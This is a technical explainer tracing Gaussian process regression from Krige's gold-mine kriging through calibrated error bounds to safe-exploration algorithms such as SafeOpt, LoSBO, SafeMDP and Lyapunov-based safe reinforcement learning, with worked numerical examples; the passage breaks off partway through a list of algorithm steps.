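# Gaussian Process Regression (Kriging) as the Basis of Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning

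## From ore sampling to Gaussian process error bounds

Safe exploration is learning by trial and error while avoiding unsafe trials. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting, observing the result and adjusting. Such a program usually learns that an action is bad by taking it. This is acceptable in a video game, but not when flying a drone or choosing settings for an electrode array in an injured patient's spine. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm designed for cases including the electrode array.

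A learner that must avoid dangerous actions has to judge whether an action is safe before trying it. It predicts the outcome from actions it has already taken, puts a margin of error around the prediction, and goes ahead only if the worst outcome within that margin is acceptable. Too narrow a margin can let the learner take a dangerous action, while one that is too wide keeps it confined to the few actions it started with.

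Much of the literature takes that margin from Gaussian process regression, a method that predicts an unknown function from a few measurements and attaches an error bar to each prediction. Geostatisticians, who used it first, call it kriging. The error bar follows from assumptions about the function, so its reliability depends on what the user knows before taking the first measurement. The main difficulty of this approach is how much the user must know in advance, and whether anyone can know it for a system with very many dimensions.

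### Krige's panels and Matheron's weights

In 1951 Daniel Krige, who worked in the gold mines of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, published a statistical treatment of an expensive valuation error. A mine divides its ore into panels, and a panel is worth digging only if its gold covers the cost of extraction. Valuers estimated a panel's grade before digging by taking the plain average of the samples from inside it or on its border. *Explaining and Connecting Kriging with Gaussian Process Regression* (Marinescu, 2024) recounts that Krige noticed a pattern in the errors. Panels with high sampled averages, which mines most wanted to dig, turned out poorer than their samples indicated, while panels with low averages turned out richer.

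Sampling error explains it. A panel reaches the top of the list partly through good ore and partly through lucky samples, and only the ore is still there when the digging starts. Krige corrected for the luck with a regression line:

estimate = m + b(x − m), with b < 1

Here m is the average grade of the whole mine, x is the panel's sampled average, and b is the variance of true panel grades divided by the variance of sampled averages. In a hypothetical mine that averages 5 grams per tonne, with b = 0.6, a panel whose samples average 12 has an estimated grade of 9.2. A panel whose samples average 2 has an estimated grade of 3.2.

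Krige's regression line gives every sample in the mine average the same weight, whether it came from the next panel or the far end of the workings. The French mathematician Georges Matheron gave each sample its own weight, based on its location and chosen to minimise the variance of the prediction error. He named the method kriging in Krige's honour, although Marinescu points out that it differs from Krige's regression. A research centre opened at the École des Mines in Paris in 1967, and according to Mines Paris' *Geostatistics History*, the applications soon spread from mining to petroleum, meteorology and pollution.

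### The kriging equations

Simple kriging, the plainest variant, starts from a known mean m and a known covariance function k, which machine learning calls a kernel. The kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated. Suppose there are n measurements y₁ … yₙ at points x₁ … xₙ, each equal to the true value plus independent noise of variance σ². The prediction at a new point x is m plus a weighted sum of the measurements' deviations from m. For a vector of weights λ, the variance of the prediction error is

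λᵀ(K + σ²I)λ − 2λᵀk(x) + k(x, x)

where K is the table of covariances between the measured points, k(x) lists the covariances between those points and the new one, and I is the identity matrix. Noise enters only on the diagonal, because each measurement shares its noise with no other. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives (K + σ²I)λ = k(x). Solving for the weights and substituting them back yields the prediction and its error variance:

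μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m)

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x)

Samples near x get large weights through k(x). Samples close to one another share their weight, because K accounts for their near redundancy. The formula also includes Krige's regression as a special case. With a single measurement taken at x, the weight reduces to k(x, x)/(k(x, x) + σ²), which is Krige's b, the variance of true values divided by the variance of measured ones.

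A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions, specified by a mean function and a kernel, under which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. Conditioning it on the measurements gives another GP, the posterior, whose mean and variance are identical to the two expressions above. Marinescu compares GP regression with each variant of kriging (ordinary kriging allows an unknown constant mean, universal kriging an unknown trend) and finds that the two methods still differ in their assumptions. Kriging requires only a mean and a covariance and gives the best linear predictor, whereas GP regression also assumes normality and gives a complete distribution. This affects how error bars can be interpreted. Under normality, two standard deviations cover about 95 per cent of cases, but if only the variance is known, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees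 only that they cover at least 75 per cent.

The method reached machine learning through engineering. In 1989 Jerome Sacks and colleagues applied it to computer experiments, where a "sample" is one run of a slow simulation and the inputs are design parameters instead of map locations. Bayesian optimisation, which Jonas Mockus had begun in the 1970s, came to use the error bar to decide where to measure next when looking for the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. Carl Rasmussen and Christopher Williams then collected the theory in their 2006 textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, which the safe-exploration papers usually cite.

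### One measurement

A single data point is enough to show how the error bar behaves. This example uses the squared-exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), where the length-scale ℓ sets how far apart two points can be for a measurement at one to help predict the value at the other. The prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1, and the noise variance is 0.01. We take one measurement at x = 0 and get a value of 2.

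| Distance from the measurement | Assumed length-scale | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Mean minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | −0.39 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.99 | −1.71 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Suppose that values below 0 are dangerous. With a length-scale of 1, the learner may step to a distance of 0.5 but not to 1. If we assume a length-scale of 2 instead, the same measurement gives a lower bound of 0.79 at distance 1, so the learner may take that step. A single measurement carries no information about how quickly the function varies, so it gives no reason to prefer either length-scale.

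The measured value also does not affect the width of the error bar, because the vector y appears in the formula for μ(x) but not in the formula for s²(x). Had the measurement been −2 or 50, the mean would have changed, but the standard deviation at distance 1 would still be 0.80. A reading of 50 would be about fifty standard deviations from the prior mean, which is overwhelming evidence that the model is wrong, yet the error bar would not widen. With the kernel fixed, the bar depends on where the samples are taken, so a user could compute every error bar for a planned series of measurements before making any of them.

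In practice, users usually fit the kernel to the data. Geostatisticians fit it to a variogram, a plot of how the squared difference between samples grows with distance, and machine-learning users choose the length-scale that makes the data most likely. The observed values then affect the error bar through the fitted kernel, and a length-scale fitted to a few points from a region where values change slowly can be badly wrong for the next region.

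### From an error bar to a calibrated bound

Two standard deviations give 95 per cent coverage at one point, looked at once, if the function really is a draw from the GP. Safe exploration needs a good deal more. The algorithm consults its bound at every candidate action and again after every measurement, and a single failure anywhere may be the harmful one. A calibrated bound is one for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

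|f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜ sₜ(x) for every option x and every round t

The bound multiplier βₜ (written √βₜ in some papers) is the number of posterior standard deviations to add and subtract. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) explicitly assume this property in their safety proof, and note that any model with this property, GP or otherwise, is sufficient for safety.

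Covering all options and all rounds at once requires wider error bounds, even when the prior is exactly right. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) shows that a multiplier of √(2 ln(|D|t²π²/6δ)) suffices when the function is a draw from the GP and the set of options D is finite. With 1,000 options, round 100 and δ = 0.01, this formula gives about 6.5, roughly three times the familiar 2.

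The prior is seldom right in that sense, because a particular robot has one response curve, which was not drawn from a GP. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) explain in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* that the GP's own error bar is Bayesian, meaning that it describes belief over many possible functions. A safety guarantee has to be frequentist, so the bound must hold for one fixed function, with chance entering only through the measurement noise. No such guarantee is possible for arbitrary functions, because they may do anything between two samples, so some limit on the function's behaviour has to come from outside the data.

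**The RKHS norm.** Most of these theorems assume a bound on the function's norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions built from the kernel. The simplest of these functions are finite weighted sums of kernel-shaped bumps centered at points xᵢ, f(x) = Σ αᵢk(x, xᵢ), with squared norm ΣΣ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). The rest of the space consists of limits of such sums. A function has a small norm if it stays close to zero and varies gently relative to the kernel.

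A function's norm depends on the kernel. Any function that passes through 2 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1 has a norm of at least 2.5 under the length-scale-1 kernel and at least 4.3 under the length-scale-2 kernel, which penalizes such a steep drop more heavily. When the measurements contain no noise, the true function lies within ‖f‖ posterior standard deviations of the mean everywhere, so the norm can serve as the multiplier. For the analyst who assumed length-scale 2, a true value of 0 at distance 1 would sit about 3.7 standard deviations below the predicted 1.75. A multiplier of 2 excludes that value and would have let the learner step onto a point well below the certified 0.79, while a multiplier of 4.3 includes it. The error bound can therefore still hold with a wrong length-scale, provided that the user knows how large the norm is under the wrong kernel.

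Measurements can raise the lower bound on the norm but cannot give an upper bound, because a narrow spike between samples can make the norm arbitrarily large without affecting the data. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, write that it "remains unclear how to reliably obtain the RKHS norm of an unknown function". They propose estimating it from data, with statistical guarantees on the estimate. Because the data cannot rule out such spikes, any guarantee of this kind requires a further assumption about which functions are plausible.

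Srinivas and colleagues note that a function drawn from a GP has, with probability one, an infinite norm in that GP's own RKHS, because the draws are rougher than the functions in the space. The theorem for GP draws and the theorems for bounded norm therefore cover different classes of functions, and neither class contains the other.

**Information gain.** When measurements are noisy, the multiplier also needs a noise term, whose size depends on the information gain γₜ. This is the most that t measurements can reveal about the function under the GP, which is the largest value of ½ ln det(I + σ⁻²K) over all ways of placing them. At a noise variance of 0.01, one measurement gives 2.31. Repeating it at the same point adds only 0.34, while measuring far away adds another 2.31. Finding the best placement exactly is computationally intractable, but always measuring where the posterior standard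 deviation is largest achieves at least 63 per cent of the maximum. Dividing that result by 0.63 therefore gives a valid upper limit on γₜ. For smooth kernels, γₜ grows slowly with the number of measurements, though much faster when the input has many dimensions.

### Two multipliers

Srinivas and colleagues proved a bound for fixed functions of limited norm, and Sui and colleagues took it over for SafeOpt. Its multiplier is

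√(2B + 300γₜ ln³(t/δ))

where B is an upper limit on the squared norm and the noise never exceeds σ. Eight years later Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved a much tighter one, which Berkenkamp and colleagues state as

B + 4σ√(γₜ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

with B now limiting the norm itself. (Chowdhury and Gopalan's own constant is √2 in place of 4.) The noise need only be sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The two terms answer to two sources of error: B covers the function's freedom to bend away between samples, and the rest covers the noise.

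With B = 1, γ = 10, t = 100, δ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the Srinivas multiplier is about 1,530 and the later one is about 2.6.

The two figures multiply slightly different standard deviations. Srinivas and colleagues add the noise variance σ² to the diagonal of the GP's kernel matrix. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem instead adds 1 + 2/T, where T is the planned number of rounds, which makes the posterior standard deviation larger. After one measurement, it is 0.71 at the measured point instead of 0.10. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) gives a general form that divides the noise term by the square root of whatever value the user adds to the diagonal. With 0.01 added and γ still at 10, the multiplier is about 6.4, so for the same standard deviation the Srinivas bound is roughly 240 times as wide.

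A multiplier of 1,530 is too large to certify anything. It gives an interval of plus or minus 152 at a point where an instrument accurate to 0.1 has just taken a reading. But a norm of at most 1 and a prior variance of 1 already imply that the function stays between −1 and 1 everywhere, so the bound is weaker than its own assumptions. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 1 at that point would take more than 23,000 repeated measurements even if the multiplier stayed at 1,530, and the multiplier grows with t. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) describes the bound as "quite loose".

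Srinivas and colleagues were analysing an optimiser that picks the option with the highest upper bound. They wanted to show how its losses grow over time, for which constants hardly matter, and they say they did not optimise them. In their experiments with GP draws, they scaled the quantity under the square root down by a factor of 5 because the optimiser did better that way. Too small a multiplier makes an optimiser lose some reward, but if a safety algorithm shrinks its multiplier in the same way, its proof no longer applies.

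The tighter formula also makes the width of the bound depend largely on the user's guess at the norm. In the Srinivas multiplier, raising the limit on the norm from 1 to 10 changes the result by less than 0.1, because the noise term is much larger than the other terms. The later formula removes the slack from the constants, so the same change raises the multiplier from 2.6 to 11.6.

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe report that both bounds tend to be very conservative in control problems, and that information gain is hard to evaluate as a concrete number. Users therefore substituted a small constant and lost the guarantee. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe instead compute the noise term from the measurements actually taken, replacing the worst-case γₜ with the determinant of the observed K. In their numerical examples, the resulting bound is often tight enough to use. It still requires a limit on the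 norm and takes the kernel as given. Most people fit the length-scale to the data, a case that the theorem does not cover and the paper lists as an open question.

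## SafeOpt: choosing experiments that stay above a safety threshold

SafeOpt uses a calibrated bound to decide which experiments a learner may run. Sui and colleagues consider a finite set of options D and an unknown function f that gives the value of each one. In round t the learner picks an option xₜ and receives a noisy reading of f(xₜ). The goal is to find the option with the highest value, but every option the learner tries must satisfy f(xₜ) ≥ h, where h is a safety threshold. To start, the learner needs a seed of at least one option already known to be safe.

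This is a bandit problem, in which each choice produces a reward but leaves the system unchanged, so an option has the same expected result on the tenth trial as on the first. A drone in mid-air is different, because each command changes the position from which the next one takes effect. Sui and colleagues accepted the restriction to bandit problems to get a simpler algorithm and stronger guarantees.

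### How the algorithm picks a trial

Besides the kernel and the multiplier, the user supplies a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much f can change per unit of distance. Each round has five steps.

1. **Confidence intervals.** The algorithm computes the GP's confidence interval for every option and intersects it with all earlier intervals for the same option, so an interval can shrink but never grow. Call its ends ℓₜ(x) and uₜ(x).
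2. **Safe set.** An option x′ enters the safe set if some option x that is already in it satisfies ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is distance. Even if f falls from x as steeply as L allows, it is still above the threshold at x′.
3. **Possible maximisers.** These are the safe options whose upper end uₜ(x) is at least as high as the best lower end in the safe set.
4. **Expanders.** A safe option x is an expander if uₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside the safe set. If the value at x turned out as high as the interval permits, the safe set would grow.
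5. **Choice.** Among the possible maximisers and the expanders, the algorithm tries the option with the widest interval.

In the previous section's example, a single measurement gave a two-standard-deviation interval from 1.78 to 2.18 at the measured point. With h = 0 and L = 2, the lower end of that interval certifies every option within a distance of 0.89 as safe. The upper end would certify options out to 1.09. The measured point is therefore an expander if any option lies between those two distances, and measuring that point again may be worthwhile.

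The safe set therefore stays the same for several rounds while repeated trials narrow the intervals, and then gains new options at once. A simpler rule, which Sui and colleagues call Safe-UCB, always tries the safe option whose interval has the highest upper end. It can get stuck because it may never try a mediocre option at the edge of the safe set, even when a much better region lies just beyond.

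### What the theorem promises

No cautious learner can reach every safe option. Suppose that it can learn f only to within ε. From a set S it can then certify, in one step, the options

R(S) = S ∪ {x : f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S}

Applying R to the seed repeatedly until no new options enter gives the safely reachable set. The theorem assumes that f has a bounded RKHS norm and the stated Lipschitz constant, that the noise never exceeds a known limit, and that the multiplier is the one Srinivas and colleagues derived. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and, after enough trials, the algorithm can identify an option whose value is within ε of the best in the safely reachable set.

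The best option the learner can reach may be well below the global optimum. If a band of unsafe settings separates the seed from a higher peak, the learner never reaches that peak. It can also fail to reach safe options. For example, on a grid with a spacing of 0.02 and L = 10, an option must exceed the threshold by 0.2 plus ε before the learner can use it to certify its neighbour as safe.

"Enough trials" is also a very large number. The condition is

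t/(βₜγₜ) ≥ C(N + 1)/ε², with C = 8/ln(1 + σ⁻²)

where N is the number of reachable options and βₜ is, in this formula, the square of the multiplier. With 100 reachable options, ε = 0.1, a squared norm of at most 1, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and the information gain held at 10, it takes more than 20 trillion trials to satisfy. The safety half of the theorem applies from the first trial. The half about finding a good option is really a proof that the search ends.

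### Simulated, recorded and flown

Sui and colleagues first tested SafeOpt on functions that matched its assumptions exactly. They drew 100 random functions from a GP on a 50 × 50 grid, started from 100 different safe seeds on each, and ran 100 rounds. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely sampled a value below the threshold, and SafeOpt came closer on average to the reachable optimum. GP-UCB, an ordinary optimiser from Srinivas and colleagues, found values above the reachable optimum but took a number of unsafe samples in the process.

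The second test used MovieLens, a public set of ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. A recommendation was "unsafe" if the user had rated the film below the overall mean, and the algorithms could recommend only films the user had rated. For one user, starting from *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four recommendations all cleared the threshold, while GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, did not. Over 300 rounds, SafeOpt still made occasional unsafe recommendations.

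The medical experiment used recordings of 351 stimulations in rats with spinal cord injuries. The stimulations covered 126 electrode configurations, each described by four numbers, and the value was the resulting muscle activity. SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable set, while GP-UCB soon chose stimulations below the safety threshold. But the experiment replayed old data, and the kernel was fitted to recorded stimulations. A clinician with a new patient would have to choose the kernel before seeing any such recordings.

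Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) ran the first test on a real robot in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. They tuned two gains in the position controller of a small commercial quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. In each five-second trial, the drone had to move one metre, and the score penalised tracking error and control effort. They used a minimum score as an indirect check for stability, because unstable controllers usually score far worse. The grid held 10,000 combinations of gains, some certain to crash the drone.

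They dropped the Lipschitz constant from the algorithm, since they regarded it as one more parameter to tune, and certified any setting whose own lower confidence bound was above the threshold, a variant Sui and colleagues had already suggested. They also set the multiplier to 2. In 30 flights no setting scored below the threshold, and the final controller was fast and smooth where the initial one had been poor. According to them, an ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have started at the corner of the grid where uncertainty was greatest, with both gains at 0.1, and the drone would have been unstable on its first flight.

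### A multiplier of 2

The theorem does not cover a multiplier of 2. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants they knew of replaced the proven multiplier with a heuristic value, typically 2, 3 or 4. The original 2015 paper does not give its settings, but they infer that its experiments did the same, which is very likely right given the size of the proven multiplier.

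To see whether the substitution matters, they generated 100 one-dimensional functions with an RKHS norm of exactly 10. They first tested the GP without SafeOpt. For each function, they fitted a GP with the correct kernel to 10,000 random data sets and counted how often the function left the two-standard-deviation band at any point. This happened for an average of 2,727 data sets per function, with a standard deviation across functions of 3,882, so the band was far less reliable for some functions than for others.

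They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, with 20 rounds per run, a correct kernel and a slightly cautious Lipschitz constant. On the worst function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs with a multiplier of 2 broke the threshold. They repeated the runs with a valid modern bound, computed from the data collected, at δ = 0.01. There were no violations with the true norm of 10, but the worst function had 1,338 violations when the norm was wrongly set at 2.5.

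| Setting | Unsafe runs, average of 100 functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75 |
| Valid bound, norm set at 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76 |
| Valid bound, true norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45 |
| Valid bound, norm set at 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69 |

The final score places the recommended option on a scale from 0 at the threshold to 100 at the function's maximum.

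The averages are much less severe than the two headline counts, and with the norm set at 2.5 the average failure rate is even below the promised 1 per cent. The guarantee still fails, because it has to hold for each function separately. The fourth column shows the drawback of using a valid bound on the norm. Even with the exact norm, which no user would have, three in ten runs never started, and when the norm was doubled as a precaution, two thirds never started.

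A correct norm also does not help if the kernel is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues assumed a length-scale four times too long, violations occurred again. They reported violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs and 9.43 per cent for the worst function. One of these figures must be wrong, because an average cannot exceed the worst case.

### Why engineers cannot supply the norm

SafeOpt's setting allows no trial period for adjusting the norm, because those trials would have to be safe too. The norm's value must therefore come from prior knowledge. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical expressions for the norm and found none that starts from something an engineer knows. Several define the norm as the limit of quantities computed at finitely many points, but these quantities require exact function values and in general also give only lower bounds on the norm.

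The squared norm is most intuitive for kernels that depend only on the difference between two points. If the function is split into waves, its squared norm is the sum of their squared heights, each divided by the kernel's strength at that frequency. For the squared-exponential kernel with length-scale ℓ, a wave of frequency ω gets a weight proportional to exp(ℓ²ω²/2). With ℓ = 1, a ripple of height 0.001 and frequency 6 adds nearly nine times as much to the squared norm as a wave of height 1 and frequency 2. An instrument accurate to 0.1 would not detect the ripple, and the ripple makes no difference to safety, yet it dominates the norm on which the safety guarantee depends.

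The ripple hardly affects the Lipschitz constant, because the large wave has a maximum slope of 2 and the ripple adds at most 0.006. Engineers do reason about limits on slope, since such a limit is the most that performance can change when a setting moves by one unit.

### LoSBO

Fiedler and colleagues therefore took the GP out of the safety decision. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), keeps the rest of SafeOpt and changes the rule for the safe set. After a reading y at option x, it adds every option x′ for which

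y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where E is a limit on the size of the noise. The proof takes two lines. The reading exceeds the true value by at most E, so f(x) ≥ y − E. The function falls by at most L per unit of distance, so f(x′) ≥ y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. Since the seed is safe, every later addition is safe as well, and with certainty instead of probability 1 − δ.

LoSBO still uses the GP to choose which safe option to try next, but a bad kernel or a small multiplier can now only waste trials. In the same experiments, LoSBO with a multiplier of 2 had no violations, failed to start in 0.018 per cent of runs and reached a final score of 90.90, better than every version of SafeOpt in the table.

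LoSBO requires a known Lipschitz constant L and a known noise bound E. The noise bound excludes normally distributed noise, which has no upper limit. LoSBO adds no assumptions to those of the original SafeOpt theorem, which already included a Lipschitz constant, bounded noise and a bound on the function's norm. However, it lacks that theorem's guarantee of finding a near-optimum. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores some functions badly, although they did not encounter any.

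Its good scores are also partly due to an unusually good estimate of L, which was computed by evaluating each test function on a fine grid and adding 10 per cent. A real user cannot do this, and estimating L from trials is circular, since those trials must already be safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests taking L from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation, which is reasonable for a car's steering controller but less convincing for an injured spinal cord. Guessing L too high also stops exploration, just as guessing the norm too high does.

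### Caution without a guarantee

Practitioners still use constant multipliers, with some justification. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) reviewed 110 hardware studies of Bayesian optimisation in general in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*. They list uses of safe variants on quadrotors, rotary drives and walking robots, and report that most practical applications set the multiplier to a constant. They write that such constants often invalidate the theory but "may still yield useful 'cautious' behavior in practice". The review shares two authors with the Fiedler paper and one with the quadrotor study, so it is not the work of an opposing group. Fiedler and colleagues also conclude that SafeOpt, as used in practice, gives caution but does not enforce hard constraints.

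A multiplier of 2 may have worked because users can put their caution into the kernel instead. Doubling the prior standard deviation halves the function's norm and, with little noise, roughly doubles the error bars near the data, so a multiplier of 2 then gives about the same margin as 4 did before. Shorter length-scales make the error bars widen closer to the data. Berkenkamp and colleagues recommended both changes to anyone unsure of the right values, and short length-scales have since become the usual choice. Users who get the kernel wrong lose this protection, and Stenger and colleagues cite work by Wischnewski and colleagues that reported safety violations for this reason. Many later studies fix the kernel's parameters in advance, but according to the review, it is not always clear how to do that for a truly unknown function.

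The record of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a method that breaks the threshold in 4 per cent of runs will usually complete a single run without a violation, and the quadrotor paper presents one run of 30 flights. A constant multiplier is a sensible engineering choice where a 4 per cent risk is acceptable, as it may be for a drone that costs little to repair. That risk is not acceptable for a patient, and the theorem cannot be cited to justify a constant multiplier.

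### Weaker assumptions since 2025

Researchers have recently tried to make the assumptions easier to meet. Tokmak and colleagues' 2025 algorithm estimates the norm from data. They used it to tune control policies in physics simulators and on a real inverted pendulum, and report better safety and performance than earlier methods.

In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) present a method that allows noise to have heavy tails or vary from one setting to another, as long as the user can simulate it. For each reading, the algorithm simulates many noise values and takes the largest as its limit, then builds the multiplier from these limits. The failure probability that the user accepts determines the number of draws. Because the limits accumulate, the multiplier grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of trials.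 The method still requires a known RKHS norm. They tested it on synthetic functions and a simulated robot arm.

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, do without the norm. The user describes how to generate random functions that resemble the unknown one, for example as sums of chosen shapes with random weights. The algorithm generates many of these functions, adjusts each to agree with the measurements, and uses the highest and lowest values at every setting as its bounds. This method can handle functions with sudden jumps, which have no Lipschitz constant. On a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motor-driven rotating arm balances a rod, it improved the controller over 20 trials without a safety violation.

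The bounds hold only if the true function behaves like another draw from the user's generator, as the paper acknowledges. It describes existing ways of bounding the norm or the Lipschitz constant from data as either heuristic or valid only on average over a distribution of functions, and its own guarantee is also valid only on average. The basic version also takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 candidate settings, one reward, one constraint and an allowed failure probability of 1 per cent, it needs more than 400,000 generated functions for each new set of bounds.

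## Learning to balance a pendulum without letting it fall

SafeOpt treats every trial as a fresh start, but in reinforcement learning each action starts from the state the last one produced. An inverted pendulum is a rod that a motor at its pivot has to keep upright. Letting the rod lean does no damage in itself, but a weak motor can lift it back only from small angles, and beyond them the rod falls. An action is therefore safe only if the system can recover from the resulting state.

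### A rover that must be able to turn back

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) was the first step from SafeOpt towards this problem. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, explores a finite Markov decision process, a limited number of states linked by actions. The learner knows where every action leads but not which states are safe. A GP predicts the safety of unvisited states from noisy readings at visited ones, under the same assumptions as in SafeOpt.

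SafeMDP visits a new state only if the lower confidence bound on its safety is above the safety threshold, an action leads there from the current safe set, and the learner can return to that set through safe states. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores every state it can safely reach, up to an accuracy ε.

The test used elevation data from Mars and a simulated rover that moved in one-metre steps over an area of 120 by 70 metres. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but Turchetta and colleagues set the limit at 25 as a precaution. The rover could enter a crater in one corner but not leave it. Without the return condition, the rover soon reached a place with no safe route to its next target. With it, the rover stayed out of the crater and explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable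 area in 525 rounds without taking an unsafe step.

This experiment did not use the proven multiplier either. Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, which in their formula adds only about 1.4 standard deviations. They also had to tune the kernel's parameters to get both safety and good exploration, and a rover on unmapped ground could not do that tuning.

### Recovery as a one-step test

A complete map of where actions lead is plausible for a rover on a grid. A pendulum's next angle depends on its mass, its friction and the motor, and engineers know these only roughly. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore made the motion itself the unknown in their 2017 paper. They write

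next state = known model(x, u) + g(x, u)

where x is the state, u is the action and g is the error of the physical model. The GP has to learn only g.

*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) showed, for a fixed controller, that a small error in the physical model can be dangerous. The simulated pendulum weighed 0.15 kg and could not recover from a lean of more than 30 degrees. The engineer's model put the mass 0.05 kg too low and left out friction. The safe region computed from that model alone included states from which the pendulum would fall. When a GP estimated the model's error from 100 measurements, the computed region lay inside the true safe region.

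The true region here is the policy's region of attraction, the set of states from which the policy always brings the system back to its goal. Checking directly whether a state belongs to it would require predicting the motion indefinitely, with the error growing at every step. With a Lyapunov function v, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, it is enough to predict one step ahead from each state. Suppose v falls at every step from every state with v(x) ≤ c except the goal. The system can then never leave this set, because v would have to rise, and it must end up at the goal. The whole set therefore belongs to the region of attraction.

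Berkenkamp and colleagues used the policy's total future cost as v. Each step removes its own cost from the total still to come, so v falls wherever that cost is positive. A discounted total, in which later costs count for less, does not always fall and needs a separate check. A poor choice of v makes the certified region smaller but not unsafe, because states where v might rise fail the test.

### Testing one state

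The GP gives the next state as a prediction μ(x) with a standard deviation s(x). Since no computer can test infinitely many states, the algorithm tests the points of a grid and adds a margin for the gaps between them. If every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, then a grid point x passes when

v(μ(x)) + L_v β s(x) < v(x) − [L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v] τ

Here β is the bound multiplier, and L_v, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants for v, the dynamics and the policy. The left side is the highest value v could take after one step, according to the confidence bound. The margin is the term in square brackets multiplied by τ.

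In a one-dimensional example, the state lies between −1 and 1, the goal is 0 and v(x) = x². The slope of v never exceeds 2, so L_v = 2. L_f and L_π are both 1, τ is 0.01 and β is 2. A state between grid points is at most 0.01 from the nearest one, so its v differs by at most 0.02. The policy's action can also differ by up to 0.01. Together, the differences in state and action shift the next state by up to 0.02 and its v by up to 0.04. The margin is the sum of the two changes in v, 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06.

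At x = 0.5, v is 0.25, so v must be below 0.19 after one step. Suppose the GP predicts a next state of 0.3, where v is 0.09. With a posterior standard deviation of 0.02, the worst case is 0.09 + 2 × 2 × 0.02 = 0.17, and the state passes. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the worst case is 0.21 and the state fails, even though the prediction is the same.

The second result is more pessimistic than necessary. With two standard deviations of 0.03, the next state is at most 0.36, where v is only 0.13. The formula gives 0.21 because it uses the slope of v at the edge of the interval, which is 2, even though the slope near this state is about 0.6. In their experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues used local limits on the slope of v instead. With this change, the safety argument still holds and more states can be certified as safe.

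### States next to the goal

States very near the goal can never pass on a finite grid. In the example, v cannot fall below 0, so a grid point can pass only if x² exceeds 0.06. This rules out every state within 0.245 of the goal, however many measurements the GP has. Making the grid four times as fine only halves this distance. Using local slope limits reduces it to a few grid spacings.

The researchers assume that these states are safe. The 2016 paper starts with a set of states in which the controller is already known to work, and adds that set to the region the test certifies. For the pendulum, this set contained leans of up to 5 degrees at speeds of up to 10 degrees per second. The group's software library, safe_learning, likewise accepts a list of states "known to be safe a priori" and exempts them from later checks.

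This assumption is enough for a single fixed controller. But the 2017 algorithm changes its policy as it learns, and a starting set that was safe under the old policy may not be safe under the new one. Either every new policy must also work in that set, or the system must switch back to the starting policy when it gets close to the goal.

### The learning loop

The algorithm repeats four steps.

1. **Policy.** It adjusts the policy to make the certified region as large as possible. The practical version lowers the predicted cost instead, with a penalty for states that fail the test.
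2. **Certified region.** It finds the largest c for which every grid point with v(x) ≤ c passes under the new policy.
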